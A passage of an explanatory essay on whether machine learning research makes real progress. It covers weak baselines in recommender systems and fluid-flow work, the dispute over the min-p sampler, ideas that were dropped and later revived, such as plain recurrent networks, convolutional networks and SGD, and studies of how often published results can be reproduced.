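A recommender system predicts which items, such as films or products, a person will choose next. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach examined 18 papers from four leading conferences that used deep learning to recommend short lists of items. They counted a paper as reproducible if they could obtain working code and at least one of its datasets, and could split the data as the original study had. When something was missing, they wrote to the paper's authors and waited 30 days. Only seven of the 18 met these conditions.

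They then compared the seven networks with much simpler methods. One of these recommends the most popular items to everybody. Another, ItemKNN, recommends items similar to those a person has already chosen. If a people chose one item, b people chose another, and c people chose both, the similarity of the two items is

c / (√(ab) + h).

The constant h reduces the similarity of items that few people have chosen. Without it, two films whose only viewer is the same person have a similarity of 1, while two films with 100 viewers each and 80 in common have a similarity of 0.8. With h = 10, the similarities become 0.09 and 0.73, so the pair with 80 shared viewers ranks higher.

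The inventors of CMN, one of the seven networks, had compared it with a version of ItemKNN that lacked this constant. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues restored the constant and tuned each simple method automatically for 35 rounds. They ran the networks with the best hyperparameters reported in the original papers. The simple methods often beat six of the seven networks. For two of those six, the table shows how often the top five recommendations included a hidden item that the person had chosen.

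| Network | Dataset | Network's result | Best simple method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMN | CiteULike-a | 80.7% | 82.3% |
| CMN | Pinterest | 68.7% | 70.2% |
| CMN | Epinions | 42.0% | 54.3% |
| NeuMF | Pinterest | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| NeuMF | MovieLens | 54.9% | 49.2% |

On Epinions, the best method was to recommend the most popular items to everybody, which CMN's inventors had not tested. On MovieLens, NeuMF clearly beat the simple methods, but SLIM, a linear method from 2011, did slightly better, at 55.9%. Later authors nevertheless used NeuMF as one of their leading baselines. Beating it therefore didn't show that a new network was better than the older, simpler methods.

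The same thing happened with two networks that use both the content of an item and people's choices. The newer one, CVAE, always beat the older one, CDL, so anyone who compared only the two would have seen steady progress. But one of the simple methods beat both networks in most tests.

The way authors split their data can also mislead. A network called SpectralCF found 50% more of the right films than the best simple method on the split its inventors published. But popular films made up far more of the test data than they would in a random split. When Ferrari Dacrema's group split the data at random, as the SpectralCF paper described, the network did about as well as recommending the most popular films to everyone. The group asked the inventors about this but got no explanation.

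The seventh network, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% better than the best simple method. Its lead over SLIM was smaller and depended on the measure.

A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible networks. We can't tell how the networks without usable code would have done. Many of the datasets were also small (a few hundred thousand ratings), and networks might have a bigger advantage on the amounts of data that large companies have.

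### When a faster solver isn't faster

McGreivy and Hakim also looked for weak baselines in their 2024 review of machine learning for fluid flow, published in Nature Machine Intelligence. Standard solvers divide space into a grid and calculate the flow in small time steps. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Researchers use a network to get a good enough answer sooner.

McGreivy and Hakim considered a comparison fair if the network and the standard solver had either the same accuracy or the same running time, and if the standard solver was efficient for the problem.

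A speed comparison can mislead when the two methods differ in accuracy. Suppose a network solves a two-dimensional flow 50 times as fast as a standard solver on a fine grid, but less accurately. Making the grid four times coarser in both directions leaves one sixteenth as many points, and many solvers can then also take time steps four times as long, so the standard solver would need only 1/64 of its original time. If its answer were still as accurate as the network's, the standard solver would be faster than the network.

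Of the 76 articles that claimed a win for machine learning, 60 broke at least one of the rules. A fair comparison might still have favored the network, but those 60 articles don't show that it would.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs of two kinds of reporting bias. Researchers may not publish studies in which machine learning loses, or they may leave out the problems on which it lost. Weak baselines can't explain all of the imbalance in published results. Of the 82 articles, 60 claim a win based on an unfair comparison, 16 claim a win without one, and only six don't claim a win. This fits with reporting bias but doesn't prove it, since researchers presumably choose problems where they expect machine learning to do well.

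### How min-p chooses words

The dispute over min-p, a method for generating text, involves several of these faults. A language model gives every possible next token, or piece of text, a probability, and a program called a sampler picks one at random. The sampler first raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A high temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance, which makes the text more varied but often incoherent.

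Many samplers therefore discard the least likely words. Top-p, a common one, keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed min-p, which keeps a word only if its probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely word's.

In one of their examples, the five most likely words have probabilities of 80%, 7%, 3%, 2% and 1%. Top-p with p = 0.9 keeps the first three. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 sets the cutoff at 8% and keeps only the first. If the model were less certain and gave its most likely word only 10%, the cutoff would fall to 1% and many more words could pass.

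The cutoff wasn't new. Contrastive decoding, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2022, discards words by the same rule before it compares the predictions of two models. Nguyen and colleagues list that work in their references. They tested the cutoff on its own.

Andrew Baker shared the min-p sampler with hobbyists, who were using it before the paper on it came out. In 2025, ICLR selected the paper for an oral presentation, which about 1% of submissions receive. A Stanford student then spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to suspect that any sampler could be made to look better than its rivals by choosing which results to show. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the evidence.

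### What the critics of min-p found

Nguyen's group asked people to rate stories from 1 to 10 for quality and diversity, and 54 raters passed the attention checks. The stories came from min-p, top-p and plain sampling, which discards nothing. The paper left out the ratings for plain sampling, a third of the data. The group added them after Schaeffer and colleagues asked about them.

The paper said that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p in all settings, but the statistical test behind this claim averaged all the settings together. In half of them, top-p used p = 0.1, a value few people would use. At that value, top-p keeps a single word whenever the most likely word has a probability of 10% or more. Its stories were therefore very similar, and at temperature 1 they scored 2.4 for diversity, compared with 5.8 for min-p.

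Schaeffer and colleagues looked at the other half of the settings and compared min-p with each rival separately, at each temperature, for both quality and diversity. Five of these 12 tests gave a p-value below 0.05. But with 12 tests, one is fairly likely to fall below 0.05 by chance, so researchers often divide the threshold by the number of tests. Only one test met this stricter threshold.

That doesn't prove the samplers are equally good. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 comparisons, which is some evidence of a small advantage. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the comparisons share the same raters and min-p stories. Every rater read the same three stories from each sampler in each setting, so a few unusually good min-p stories could have produced the difference.

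In one experiment, a language model judged whether each sampler's writing was better than that of plain sampling. The paper also tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain sampling. It reported the better of two results for min-p, a win rate of 52.0% instead of 50.1%, and the worse of two for top-p, 50.1% instead of 50.4%. With a margin of error of about 3.7 points, all four are practically ties. Min-p's highest win rate was 56.5%, at temperature 1.5, but the same settings with another seed gave 52.9%.

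Schaeffer's group then tested four samplers on school mathematics problems, using the same number of settings for each and about 6,000 hours of computing on A100 chips. Schaeffer (2025) reports in a blog post that the choice of sampler made little difference for 15 of 18 models, while top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen's group objected that the test had used the wrong prompt format for most of the models. With the format corrected, min-p did better for two models and the overall result hardly changed.

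This experiment compared the best scores that users could get by tuning, which often came at low temperatures, but Nguyen and colleagues recommend min-p mainly for high ones. In their own test on difficult science questions, min-p scored 34.6% and top-p 34.4% at temperature 1. At temperature 3, min-p scored 22.8% and top-p 2.0%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%, and even min-p did no better than that at temperature 3.

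The paper had also claimed that more than 54,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub used min-p, and that these projects had 1.1 million "stars", which are a bit like bookmarks. By Schaeffer's count, the leading language-model projects had only 453,000 stars combined. The paper's figures came from a search for "min-p" that returned many unrelated results. Three of the four reviewers and the area chair had praised the method's adoption, so the error may have improved the paper's chances of acceptance.

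### The reply and what followed

Nguyen and colleagues withdrew the adoption figures and explained the mistake in a revised version of the paper. They now list well-known software that offers min-p, with hundreds of thousands of stars in total. This shows that min-p is available to many people, but not how many of them use it.

They also ran a new study with human raters, after discovering that the software in the first study discarded words before applying the temperature, when they had meant it to do the reverse. The order can matter a lot. In the example with the 80% word, min-p keeps only that word if it acts first. If the program applies a temperature of 2 first, the 1% word rises from 1/80 as likely as the top word to about 1/9, and all five words pass the cutoff of 1/10.

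At temperature 1, the samplers again received similar ratings. At temperature 2 with looser cutoffs, min-p scored 6.0 for quality and top-p scored 1.4. Nguyen and colleagues see this as confirmation that min-p keeps text coherent when other samplers fail. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that all the samplers produced better stories at temperature 1, so a user could simply lower the temperature.

A high temperature might still be worthwhile if it made the stories more varied. The new study seemed to show this, with a diversity score of 7.8 for min-p, but according to Schaeffer and colleagues, the public data give 5.8. With that correction, the study's highest diversity score is 7.1, for min-p with a stricter cutoff. Top-p scored 7.0 at the same temperature, a difference well within the margin of error. Nguyen's group cites outside tests that favored min-p, though, so the question isn't entirely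 settled.

Meanwhile, other researchers built on the original claim. According to Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, *Artificial Hivemind*, which won an award at NeurIPS in 2025, found that language models gave very similar answers even with min-p and concluded that developers would have to change how they train the models. Schaeffer objects that min-p was never shown to increase diversity, so its failure is little evidence about better samplers. This is a reasonable objection to the conclusion, but Schaeffer also repeats the original critique's stronger claim that min-p does not improve diversity, although the critique cautioned that new evidence might lead to different conclusions.

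In 2026, ICLR gave an oral presentation to another sampler, p-less, which had min-p as one of its main baselines. With default settings, p-less seemed clearly better than the other samplers, but in a broader search of settings on one mathematics test, it scored 0.267 and top-p scored 0.264.

According to Schaeffer, conferences had rejected the critique more than once by April 2026. A journal later accepted it, and the ML Reproducibility Challenge (2026), now an official track at NeurIPS, gave it an Outstanding Paper Award. This recognition came about a year and a half after the original paper's oral presentation.

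### How far back researchers look

If researchers seldom read older work, they are more likely to miss a strong baseline or present an old idea as new. In *Forgotten Knowledge*, a 2023 study of about 71,500 papers on language processing, Singh, Rungta and colleagues found that 62% of cited works were from the five years before the citing paper and about 17% were more than ten years old. The typical age of cited work rose between 1990 and 2014, then began to fall.

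Researchers in a fast-growing field would cite recent and older papers in roughly the proportions Singh and colleagues found even if they had no preference for new work. Suppose the number of papers published grows by 20% a year and researchers pick their references at random from everything ever published. About 60% of references (1 − 1/1.2⁵) would be to papers from the last five years, and about 16% (1/1.2¹⁰) would be to papers more than ten years old.

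Growth in the number of papers may not be the whole explanation. In *Citation Amnesia*, a 2024 study of 20 academic fields, Wahle and colleagues found that the age of cited work had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in language processing and by 5.5% in machine learning. They concluded that this growth did not directly cause the decline.

A paper can reasonably cite mostly recent work, because the strongest competitor is often recent, and a recent paper may explain an old idea better than the original or report a better-tuned version of it. Citing many old papers doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. CMN's inventors included ItemKNN, a traditional method, but in a weakened form. Mult-VAE's inventors compared their network with methods from 2008 and 2011, and it held up best of the seven networks that Ferrari Dacrema's group first tested.

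## Whether sound ideas were dropped without good reason

How strongly a failure counts against an idea depends on how many settings people tried and how many of those would have worked if the idea were sound. Readers who see an older method lose in a table may assume that somebody gave it a fair trial.

### What a failed trial shows

Suppose researchers think a new idea has a 30% chance of being sound, and that a sound idea would improve their results in 5% of the settings they might plausibly try. They try n settings and none of them helps. If the idea is unsound, this was bound to happen. If it is sound, this had a probability of 0.95ⁿ. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives

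P(sound after n failures) = 0.3 × 0.95ⁿ / (0.3 × 0.95ⁿ + 0.7).

After ten failures, 0.95ⁿ is about 0.6, so the chance that the idea is sound is 0.18/0.88, or about 20%. It takes 41 failures to bring the chance below 5%, and after a hundred it is about 0.3%. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence that a delicate idea is unsound, even if they are a good reason to work on something else. They are much stronger evidence against a robust idea. For an idea that would work in half of the settings if it were sound, ten failures would leave a chance of only 0.04%.

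The calculation assumes that an unsound idea never appears to work, but this makes little difference. If luck made unsound ideas look good in 1% of settings, an idea that failed a hundred times would have a 0.7% chance of being sound instead of 0.3%.

It also assumes that the trials are independent, which matters far more. Someone who tested Hang and colleagues' small starting weights with the usual constant of 10⁻⁵ could have tried a hundred learning rates and seen almost no benefit at any of them. Suppose there is an even chance that a group's code contains a detail like this that stops a sound idea from working at any setting. After a hundred failures, there is still an 18% chance that the idea is sound, and more trials with the same code would hardly lower it.

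Ten groups that each wrote their own code and tried ten settings would learn more from the same hundred trials. If all of them failed, the chance would fall to about 4%. But they would have to know about each other's failures, which researchers seldom publish.

### Deep networks with random starting weights

Before about 2006, few researchers managed to train networks with many layers. After that, a popular remedy was to train the layers one at a time before training the whole network. Many people thought that gradient descent couldn't train such networks from random starting weights.

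In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio traced part of the trouble to the size of those weights. A common rule at the time gave them a variance of 1/(3n), where n is the number of inputs. With that variance, each layer shrinks small signals by a factor of √3, so ten layers make them 243 times smaller. The gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the network. Glorot and Bengio prevented this shrinkage by proposing a variance that comes to 1/n when the layers are equally wide. This is essentially the rule that He and colleagues later corrected for networks that set negative signals to zero.

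Sutskever and colleagues showed in 2013 that SGD could train deep networks that people had thought needed a much more elaborate optimizer. This required well-chosen starting weights and carefully tuned momentum, which means moving the weights along a running average of past gradients. Momentum didn't help when the starting weights were bad, and networks with good starting weights did much worse without it. Someone who tested only one of these changes could easily have missed the benefit.

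Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one piece at a time and carry a summary forward, had a similar reputation. In *Learning Longer Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mikolov, Joulin and colleagues (2014) recall the long-held belief that simple optimizers struggle to train these networks because the gradient fades over many steps. They made part of the network's weights close to the identity matrix, which passes a signal on almost unchanged. Their modified network did about as well as the LSTM, a much more complicated recurrent network.

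Missing details held these networks back, but other things also changed in the same years. *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (Lipton, Berkowitz and Elkan, 2015) credits the success of recurrent networks to new designs and parallel computing as well as better optimization.

### Hardware as a rival explanation

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that neural networks were neglected for so long in large part because of the computers of the time. In a "hardware lottery", an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

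According to Hooker, researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before deep networks became popular. In 1963 they first described the method for calculating gradients through several layers, and in 1989 they combined it with image-processing networks. But ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large matrices, which is most of the work in a neural network. Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games, could do many simple calculations at once, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, a Google project used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

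Software mattered too. Until the mid-1990s, most AI researchers used LISP and Prolog, languages that suited programs based on logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write.

Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because He and colleagues' 30-layer network learned with one rule for setting the starting weights and not with the other. But the right rule would have been of limited use to someone in 1990 who lacked the computing power to train a large network. Hooker argues more generally that a breakthrough needs several things to go right, and that lacking any one of them can prevent it. It therefore makes little sense to divide the delay into shares due to hardware, missing know-how, and the distrust of neural networks that LeCun blamed.

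Hooker's recent example is capsule networks, a 2017 image-recognition design meant to handle rotated objects better. Their unusual operations run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialized for multiplying matrices. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, an alternative way to generate text that might prove better in the long run but lacks efficient hardware. Nobody knows whether either idea would outperform its competitors on chips that suited it.

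### Convolutional networks after the vision transformer

Convolutional networks, which look for patterns by sliding small filters across an image, dominated image recognition for almost a decade. In 2020, researchers introduced a competitor, the vision transformer, based on the transformer, a 2017 design that most language models now use. A transformer lets each part of its input draw information directly from every other part, through an operation called attention. The vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats them like the words of a text.

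Many researchers soon concluded that vision transformers were better, especially for large models. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* states that they beat ResNets, a family of convolutional networks from 2015, "by a significant margin" when models and datasets are both large. But the ResNets in these comparisons were often trained with outdated methods.

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) improved the training of the network ResNet-50 without changing the network itself. The version in the PyTorch library scored 76.1% on ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Wightman and colleagues reached 80.4% with a recipe that included a different optimizer and loss, images blended from two photographs, and 600 passes through the data instead of 90. Longer training explains only part of the gain, since another of their recipes scored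 78.1% with 100 passes. Luck explains almost none of it, since the standard deviation was only 0.1 points when they trained the network with 100 different seeds.

They then compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. They worked out a good training recipe for each network and trained each network with both.

| Network | ResNet-50's recipe | DeiT-S's recipe |
|---|---|---|
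| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

When both networks are trained with the same recipe, either can win, depending on which one the recipe suits. When each used its own recipe, DeiT-S led by 0.5 points, down from a 3.7-point gap between its originally published score and that of PyTorch's ResNet-50. On a newer set of photographs, it led by 1.3 points. The transformer still had an advantage, but a much smaller one than the old comparison suggested.

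*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) describes a convolutional network that competed well with leading vision transformers. Researchers had already studied many of its design choices separately, but never together.

These networks were still fairly small. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) tested the belief about large models by training NFNets, a family of convolutional networks, on about four billion images. They kept the original design and tuned only simple hyperparameters such as the learning rate. Their best network scored 90.4% on ImageNet after about 110,000 core-hours of initial training on Google's TPU-v4 chips. Comparable vision transformers had scored 90.2% to 90.45%, and Smith and colleagues estimated that these would need 120,000 to 280,000 core-hours on the same chips.

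Three of the four researchers had helped invent NFNets, and they acknowledge that they had optimized the networks for these chips. Still, their result is good evidence that convolutional networks fell behind partly because nobody had trained them with as much computing power. The hardware lottery is a weaker explanation here, because both kinds of network ran well on the same chips.

Researchers could have had good reasons to switch anyway. As Smith and colleagues point out, a transformer can use similar components for text and images. A company building a model that handles both might choose a transformer even if a convolutional network recognized photographs just as well.

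### Recurrent networks after the transformer

Transformers also replaced recurrent networks in language processing. In 2019, friends were telling the independent researcher Stephen Merity that the LSTM was "dead technology". In *Single Headed Attention RNN*, Merity (2019) imagines a history in which nobody published the transformer, and asks how good recurrent networks might have become if the field had kept working on them.

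Merity added a simple form of attention to a four-layer LSTM and trained it in about a day on a single GPU. The benchmark, enwik8, is a collection of Wikipedia text scored by the average number of bits needed to encode each character, where lower is better. The LSTM scored 1.330 without attention and 1.076 with it. A transformer with somewhat fewer weights scored 1.06, and the best transformer in Merity's comparison scored 0.99.

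This comparison doesn't show how much attention helped, because Merity used the same hyperparameters for both versions and hadn't tuned them for the LSTM without attention. Melis and colleagues had reached 1.195 with an ordinary LSTM, but that was still well behind the version with attention. The experiment therefore suggests that the field was right to value attention and perhaps too quick to discard the LSTM.

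Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, looked for the details that had limited simpler recurrent networks. A related design, the state-space model, already performed very well on the Long Range Arena, a set of tasks with very long inputs. Its inventors had derived it from control theory, and other researchers had credited much of its success to its special starting weights. Orvieto and colleagues started with a plain recurrent network and changed one thing after another until it performed as well as the state-space model.

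A recurrent network calculates its new summary x from the old one and the next input u. The traditional formula is

xₖ = σ(Axₖ₋₁ + Buₖ),

where A and B are matrices of weights and σ is a nonlinear function, such as one that squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. People thought σ was essential. Orvieto and colleagues removed it, and accuracy on a task called ListOps rose from 43.9% to 50.4%. The full network could still learn complicated patterns because it had other nonlinear functions between its recurrent layers.

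Removing σ also allowed much faster training, because a computer no longer had to finish each step before starting the next. Without σ, the formula for two steps is x₂ = A²x₀ + ABu₁ + Bu₂, so the computer can work on separate stretches of the sequence at the same time and combine the results afterward.

The remaining changes concerned memory. Suppose A multiplies one number in the summary by λ at each step. After 1,000 steps, an input's influence has been multiplied by λ¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero for λ = 0.9 but 0.37 for λ = 0.999. If λ is above 1, the summary grows out of control. Orvieto and colleagues wrote λ in a form that made it easy to keep below 1, and chose starting values that preserved distant inputs. With λ so close to 1, random inputs accumulate until the summary is much larger than a single input, about 22 times larger when λ = 0.999, so the team also rescaled the signals.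 With all these changes, their network matched state-space models on every task in the benchmark, including two on which the original network had done no better than guessing.

So plain recurrent networks were far better than people had thought, at least on these tasks. But transformers do badly on most of the Long Range Arena, so the results don't show that recurrent networks could have replaced them as language models.

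Hardware explains much of the decline of recurrent networks. During training, a transformer can process all the words of a text at once, which suits GPUs, whereas a traditional recurrent network has to go through them in order. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) describes simplified versions of the LSTM that avoid this problem. A new need to process longer texts also helped recurrent networks return, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for standard attention but only doubles it for a recurrent layer.

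Recurrent layers have returned mostly in combination with attention, as in IBM's Granite 4.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, both from 2025. Researchers are still working out how to tune such hybrids. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that, with AdamW, the same learning rate was best for a small hybrid and one four times as wide.

### Plain SGD for reinforcement learning

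After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Most developers use AdamW for this because they used it in earlier stages, and according to *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), they carried it over "essentially unchanged". Few people considered plain SGD, which had a reputation for training transformers badly.

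Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried it anyway in *Do We Need Adam?*, which ICML selected for an oral presentation in July. The table shows average scores on six tests of mathematics and science, with long answers allowed.

| Model | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 69.5 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 58.2 | 56.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 27.6 | 29.6 |

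SGD also needs less memory, because it doesn't keep AdamW's two running averages for each weight. This saved 15.7 gigabytes for the smallest model.

The crucial detail was the learning rate. In most experiments, Mukherjee and colleagues used 0.000001 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD, which is 100,000 times higher. AdamW divides each step by the gradient's recent size, √v, so the tiny gradients in reinforcement learning raised its effective learning rate to between 1 and 10 for most weights. On the larger Qwen3 model, SGD worked well at rates of 0.1 and 1, did worse at 0.01 and failed at 10. Anyone who tried several rates close to AdamW's would have seen SGD fail every time for the same reason.

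Mukherjee and colleagues say SGD often outperforms AdamW, but they report no search for AdamW's best learning rate. SGD's largest lead, 8.7 points on a set of programming tests, might shrink if somebody tuned AdamW as well. The evidence that SGD can roughly match AdamW is stronger.

Their explanation is also open to question. They found that √v varied 22 times less between weights in reinforcement learning than in ordinary training, so they suggest that AdamW's separate step sizes matter less. But if all the values of √v are smaller, the differences between them will be smaller too, even if their ratios are the same. The effective learning rates still ranged from about 0.1 to 100.

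They also found that momentum didn't consistently help and often did harm. But *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) reports that stronger momentum makes training more stable if the learning rate is lower, with similar or slightly better results.

Despite SGD's return, people may still have been right to avoid it elsewhere. In the experiments on hybrid networks trained to predict text, SGD's loss was 46% higher than AdamW's, and raising SGD's learning rate another tenfold barely helped. However, *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports that large learning rates and added clipping closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam. For a model with 355 million weights, the loss was 3.21 with Adam, 4.78 with ordinary SGD and 3.28 with the modified version. Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language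 Models*, found that plain SGD can also work with very small batches. They point out that people who try small batches often leave most other settings unchanged.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the gap between Adam and SGD. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) lists causes in the data, the network and the optimizer, and notes that earlier studies often looked at them separately. Whatever the cause, someone who didn't know which changes SGD needed would have been sensible to choose Adam.

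### Evidence that most dropped ideas deserved it

The best evidence that the field usually drops ideas for good reason comes from transformers. By 2021, researchers had proposed many changes to the original design, but the most popular models used few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Fedus, Narang and colleagues put more than 40 of these changes into one program and tested them on tasks including translation, summarizing and answering questions. Most of the changes brought no meaningful improvement.

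The researchers asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code for mistakes, and all six who replied said it was correct. But they kept the hyperparameters fixed, with a few exceptions, and some methods may have needed different settings. To test this, they tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still higher than the ordinary transformer's 2.182.

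With the numbers from the earlier calculation, 25 failures would lower the chance that an idea is sound from 30% to about 11%. A single failure lowers it only to 29%. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether the other methods could work with the right settings. Fedus and colleagues reply that a truly useful improvement shouldn't depend much on hyperparameters. They add that if poor settings were the problem, more of the methods should have gotten good ones by luck.

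Some of the changes that did help were very simple. SwiGLU, which replaces a function inside the network, lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. RMS normalization is a simpler way to rescale signals. Both are now standard in open language models, so researchers kept at least some of the ideas that still helped in new code.

Several of the other successful methods were developed in the program that Fedus and colleagues used for their tests. These methods may have been better, or they may have relied on details of that program. If they relied on such details, some of the failed methods might work in the programs where their inventors developed them, but most users would still have had little reason to adopt the failed ones.

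Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the exercise with 19 mostly newer changes and a model with 1.2 billion weights. They measured average accuracy on 12 tests and used three seeds to estimate how much the original model's score varied. Only two changes brought a statistically clear improvement after correction for the number of comparisons, and five clearly lowered accuracy. One of the two that helped, HybridNorm, then failed to train at 3 billion weights with any of three seeds.

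But a strict test can also reject useful ideas. Zhao and colleagues trained seven other promising versions at the larger size, and all seven beat the original by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Six of them had not passed the strict test at the smaller size. This is encouraging for those six, but they trained the larger original model with only one seed, and if that run was unlucky, all seven versions would look better than they are.

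The study may also include an example of how a sound idea gets a bad reputation. Zhao and colleagues left out part of the HyperConnections method because their shared code couldn't support it. Their version lost two points at the smaller size and failed to train at the larger one. They disclose the omission, but someone who reads only the table would think the complete method had failed.

### Why nobody can count the lost ideas

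Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and SGD had thousands of users before they went out of fashion. People remembered them, had working code and sometimes had a personal interest in bringing them back. An idea that appeared in one paper and failed in two other laboratories has none of these advantages, so we can't use the history of these three methods to estimate how often such an idea was sound.

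We also know about these cases only because the ideas returned. Suppose a historian finds 20 sound ideas that researchers dropped and later revived. The field has dropped 40 such ideas if half of them return, but 2,000 if only one in a hundred does. Nobody knows what share return, so we can't work out the total from the revivals.

Hooker describes a similar difficulty in telling whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. Revivals can also make an old method look better than it is, because a researcher who wants to rescue it has a reason to tune it more than its rival.

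A better estimate would require thorough tests of a random sample of abandoned ideas. Trying 100 settings for each of 100 ideas would take 10,000 training runs. If sound ideas worked in 5% of settings, the runs would find a working setting for more than 99% of them. But if there were a 50% chance for each idea that some detail of the test code would stop it from working, the runs would miss about half of the sound ideas, which would look the same as unsound ones.

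## Whether outsiders can reproduce published results

Estimates of the share of papers whose results outsiders can reproduce range from 8% to about 64%. They differ so much mainly because they come from different tests, and a paper can fail most of these tests without being wrong.

### Rebuilding a method from its paper

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) describes attempts to reimplement 255 papers, dated 1984 to 2017, without looking at the authors' code. Raff began the work on these papers between 2012 and 2017, mostly to add methods to a software library.

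Raff counted an attempt as successful if his own code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. For very large speedups, the right order of magnitude was enough, so a speedup of 300 times could confirm a claim of 700 times. If a paper ranked its method against others, at least 90% of the rankings had to match. As a last resort, Raff accepted a score within 10% of the published one. That margin would be too loose for many deep learning papers, which improve on earlier results by less than 10%.

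By this standard, Raff succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper, and readability had the strongest link to success. Raff measured it by the number of readings it took to write what seemed like a complete program, and all 45 papers that took only one reading succeeded. But this measure partly depends on the outcome, because someone who is struggling with a method will keep going back to the paper.

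Papers that stated their hyperparameters, or how the authors chose them, were also reproduced more often. This fits the view that missing settings make sound methods fail. Papers that focused on theory were reproduced less often than those that focused more on experiments. An outline of the algorithm helped if it was nearly as detailed as real code, but papers with only a terse list of steps were reproduced less often than papers with no outline.

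Ten of the 26 features were statistically significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight would still be significant after correcting for the number of tests, but the number of tables and the number of equations per page would not.

Papers whose authors had released code were not clearly easier or harder to rebuild. Raff never looked at the code before succeeding, so the comparison doesn't measure how useful the code was. It suggests that authors who share code don't necessarily write more complete papers. Some may even leave out details because they expect readers to find them in the code.

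Help from authors seems to have mattered a great deal. Raff wrote to authors about 50 papers and got replies about 26. Raff reproduced 22 of those 26, but only one of the other 24. The success rate was about 68% for the remaining 205 papers, compared with 46% for these 50, so Raff had probably written mainly about the difficult ones.

An email can convey only what its writer can put into words, so if the replies are why the reproductions succeeded, most of the missing knowledge wasn't tacit and could have gone into the paper. But authors who answer questions may also write more careful papers, and Raff suggests that a reply may have made the person attempting the reproduction try harder.

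Raff didn't record why each attempt failed, but recalled that the main reasons were unclear notation, missing steps, gradients the authors hadn't written out, and seemingly minor details that mattered a lot. Raff rarely suspected that a result was false. One success took four and a half years of occasional work, and would have counted as a failure if Raff had given up after four. Raff therefore proposed that researchers measure how long a reproduction takes instead of classifying papers as reproducible or irreproducible.

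Raff's 63.5% success rate is a poor estimate for deep learning today. Raff, an experienced researcher, made all the attempts and chose the papers out of interest. Many of the methods were older and simpler than deep networks, and some were so well known that lecture notes could supply what the papers left out. Raff reproduced the deep learning papers more often than expected, but never reproduced a paper that needed a cluster of computers, as many current papers on language models do.

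### Running the authors' own code

An outsider who has the authors' code doesn't need to guess the details the paper leaves out. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, researchers tried to replicate 30 highly cited AI studies, using the original materials when they could get them. They dropped eight studies that needed data or hardware they couldn't practically obtain. Of the other 22, they fully reproduced six and partly reproduced five.

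The reported success rate was 50%, or 11 of 22 studies. Counting the eight dropped studies as failures lowers it to 37%. Among the articles that shared both code and data, 86% were at least partly reproducible. This strongly supports sharing, although authors who share both may also be more careful in other ways.

In 2026, AI agents made it possible to check many more papers. SAI, a research-review company co-founded by the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, examined all 168 papers that ICML 2026 selected for oral presentation from almost 24,000 submissions. SAI's program downloads a paper's code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the results with the paper's claims. The Chinese technology press article *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (机器之心, 2026) reports that 104 of the papers had public code and that SAI completed runs for 105.

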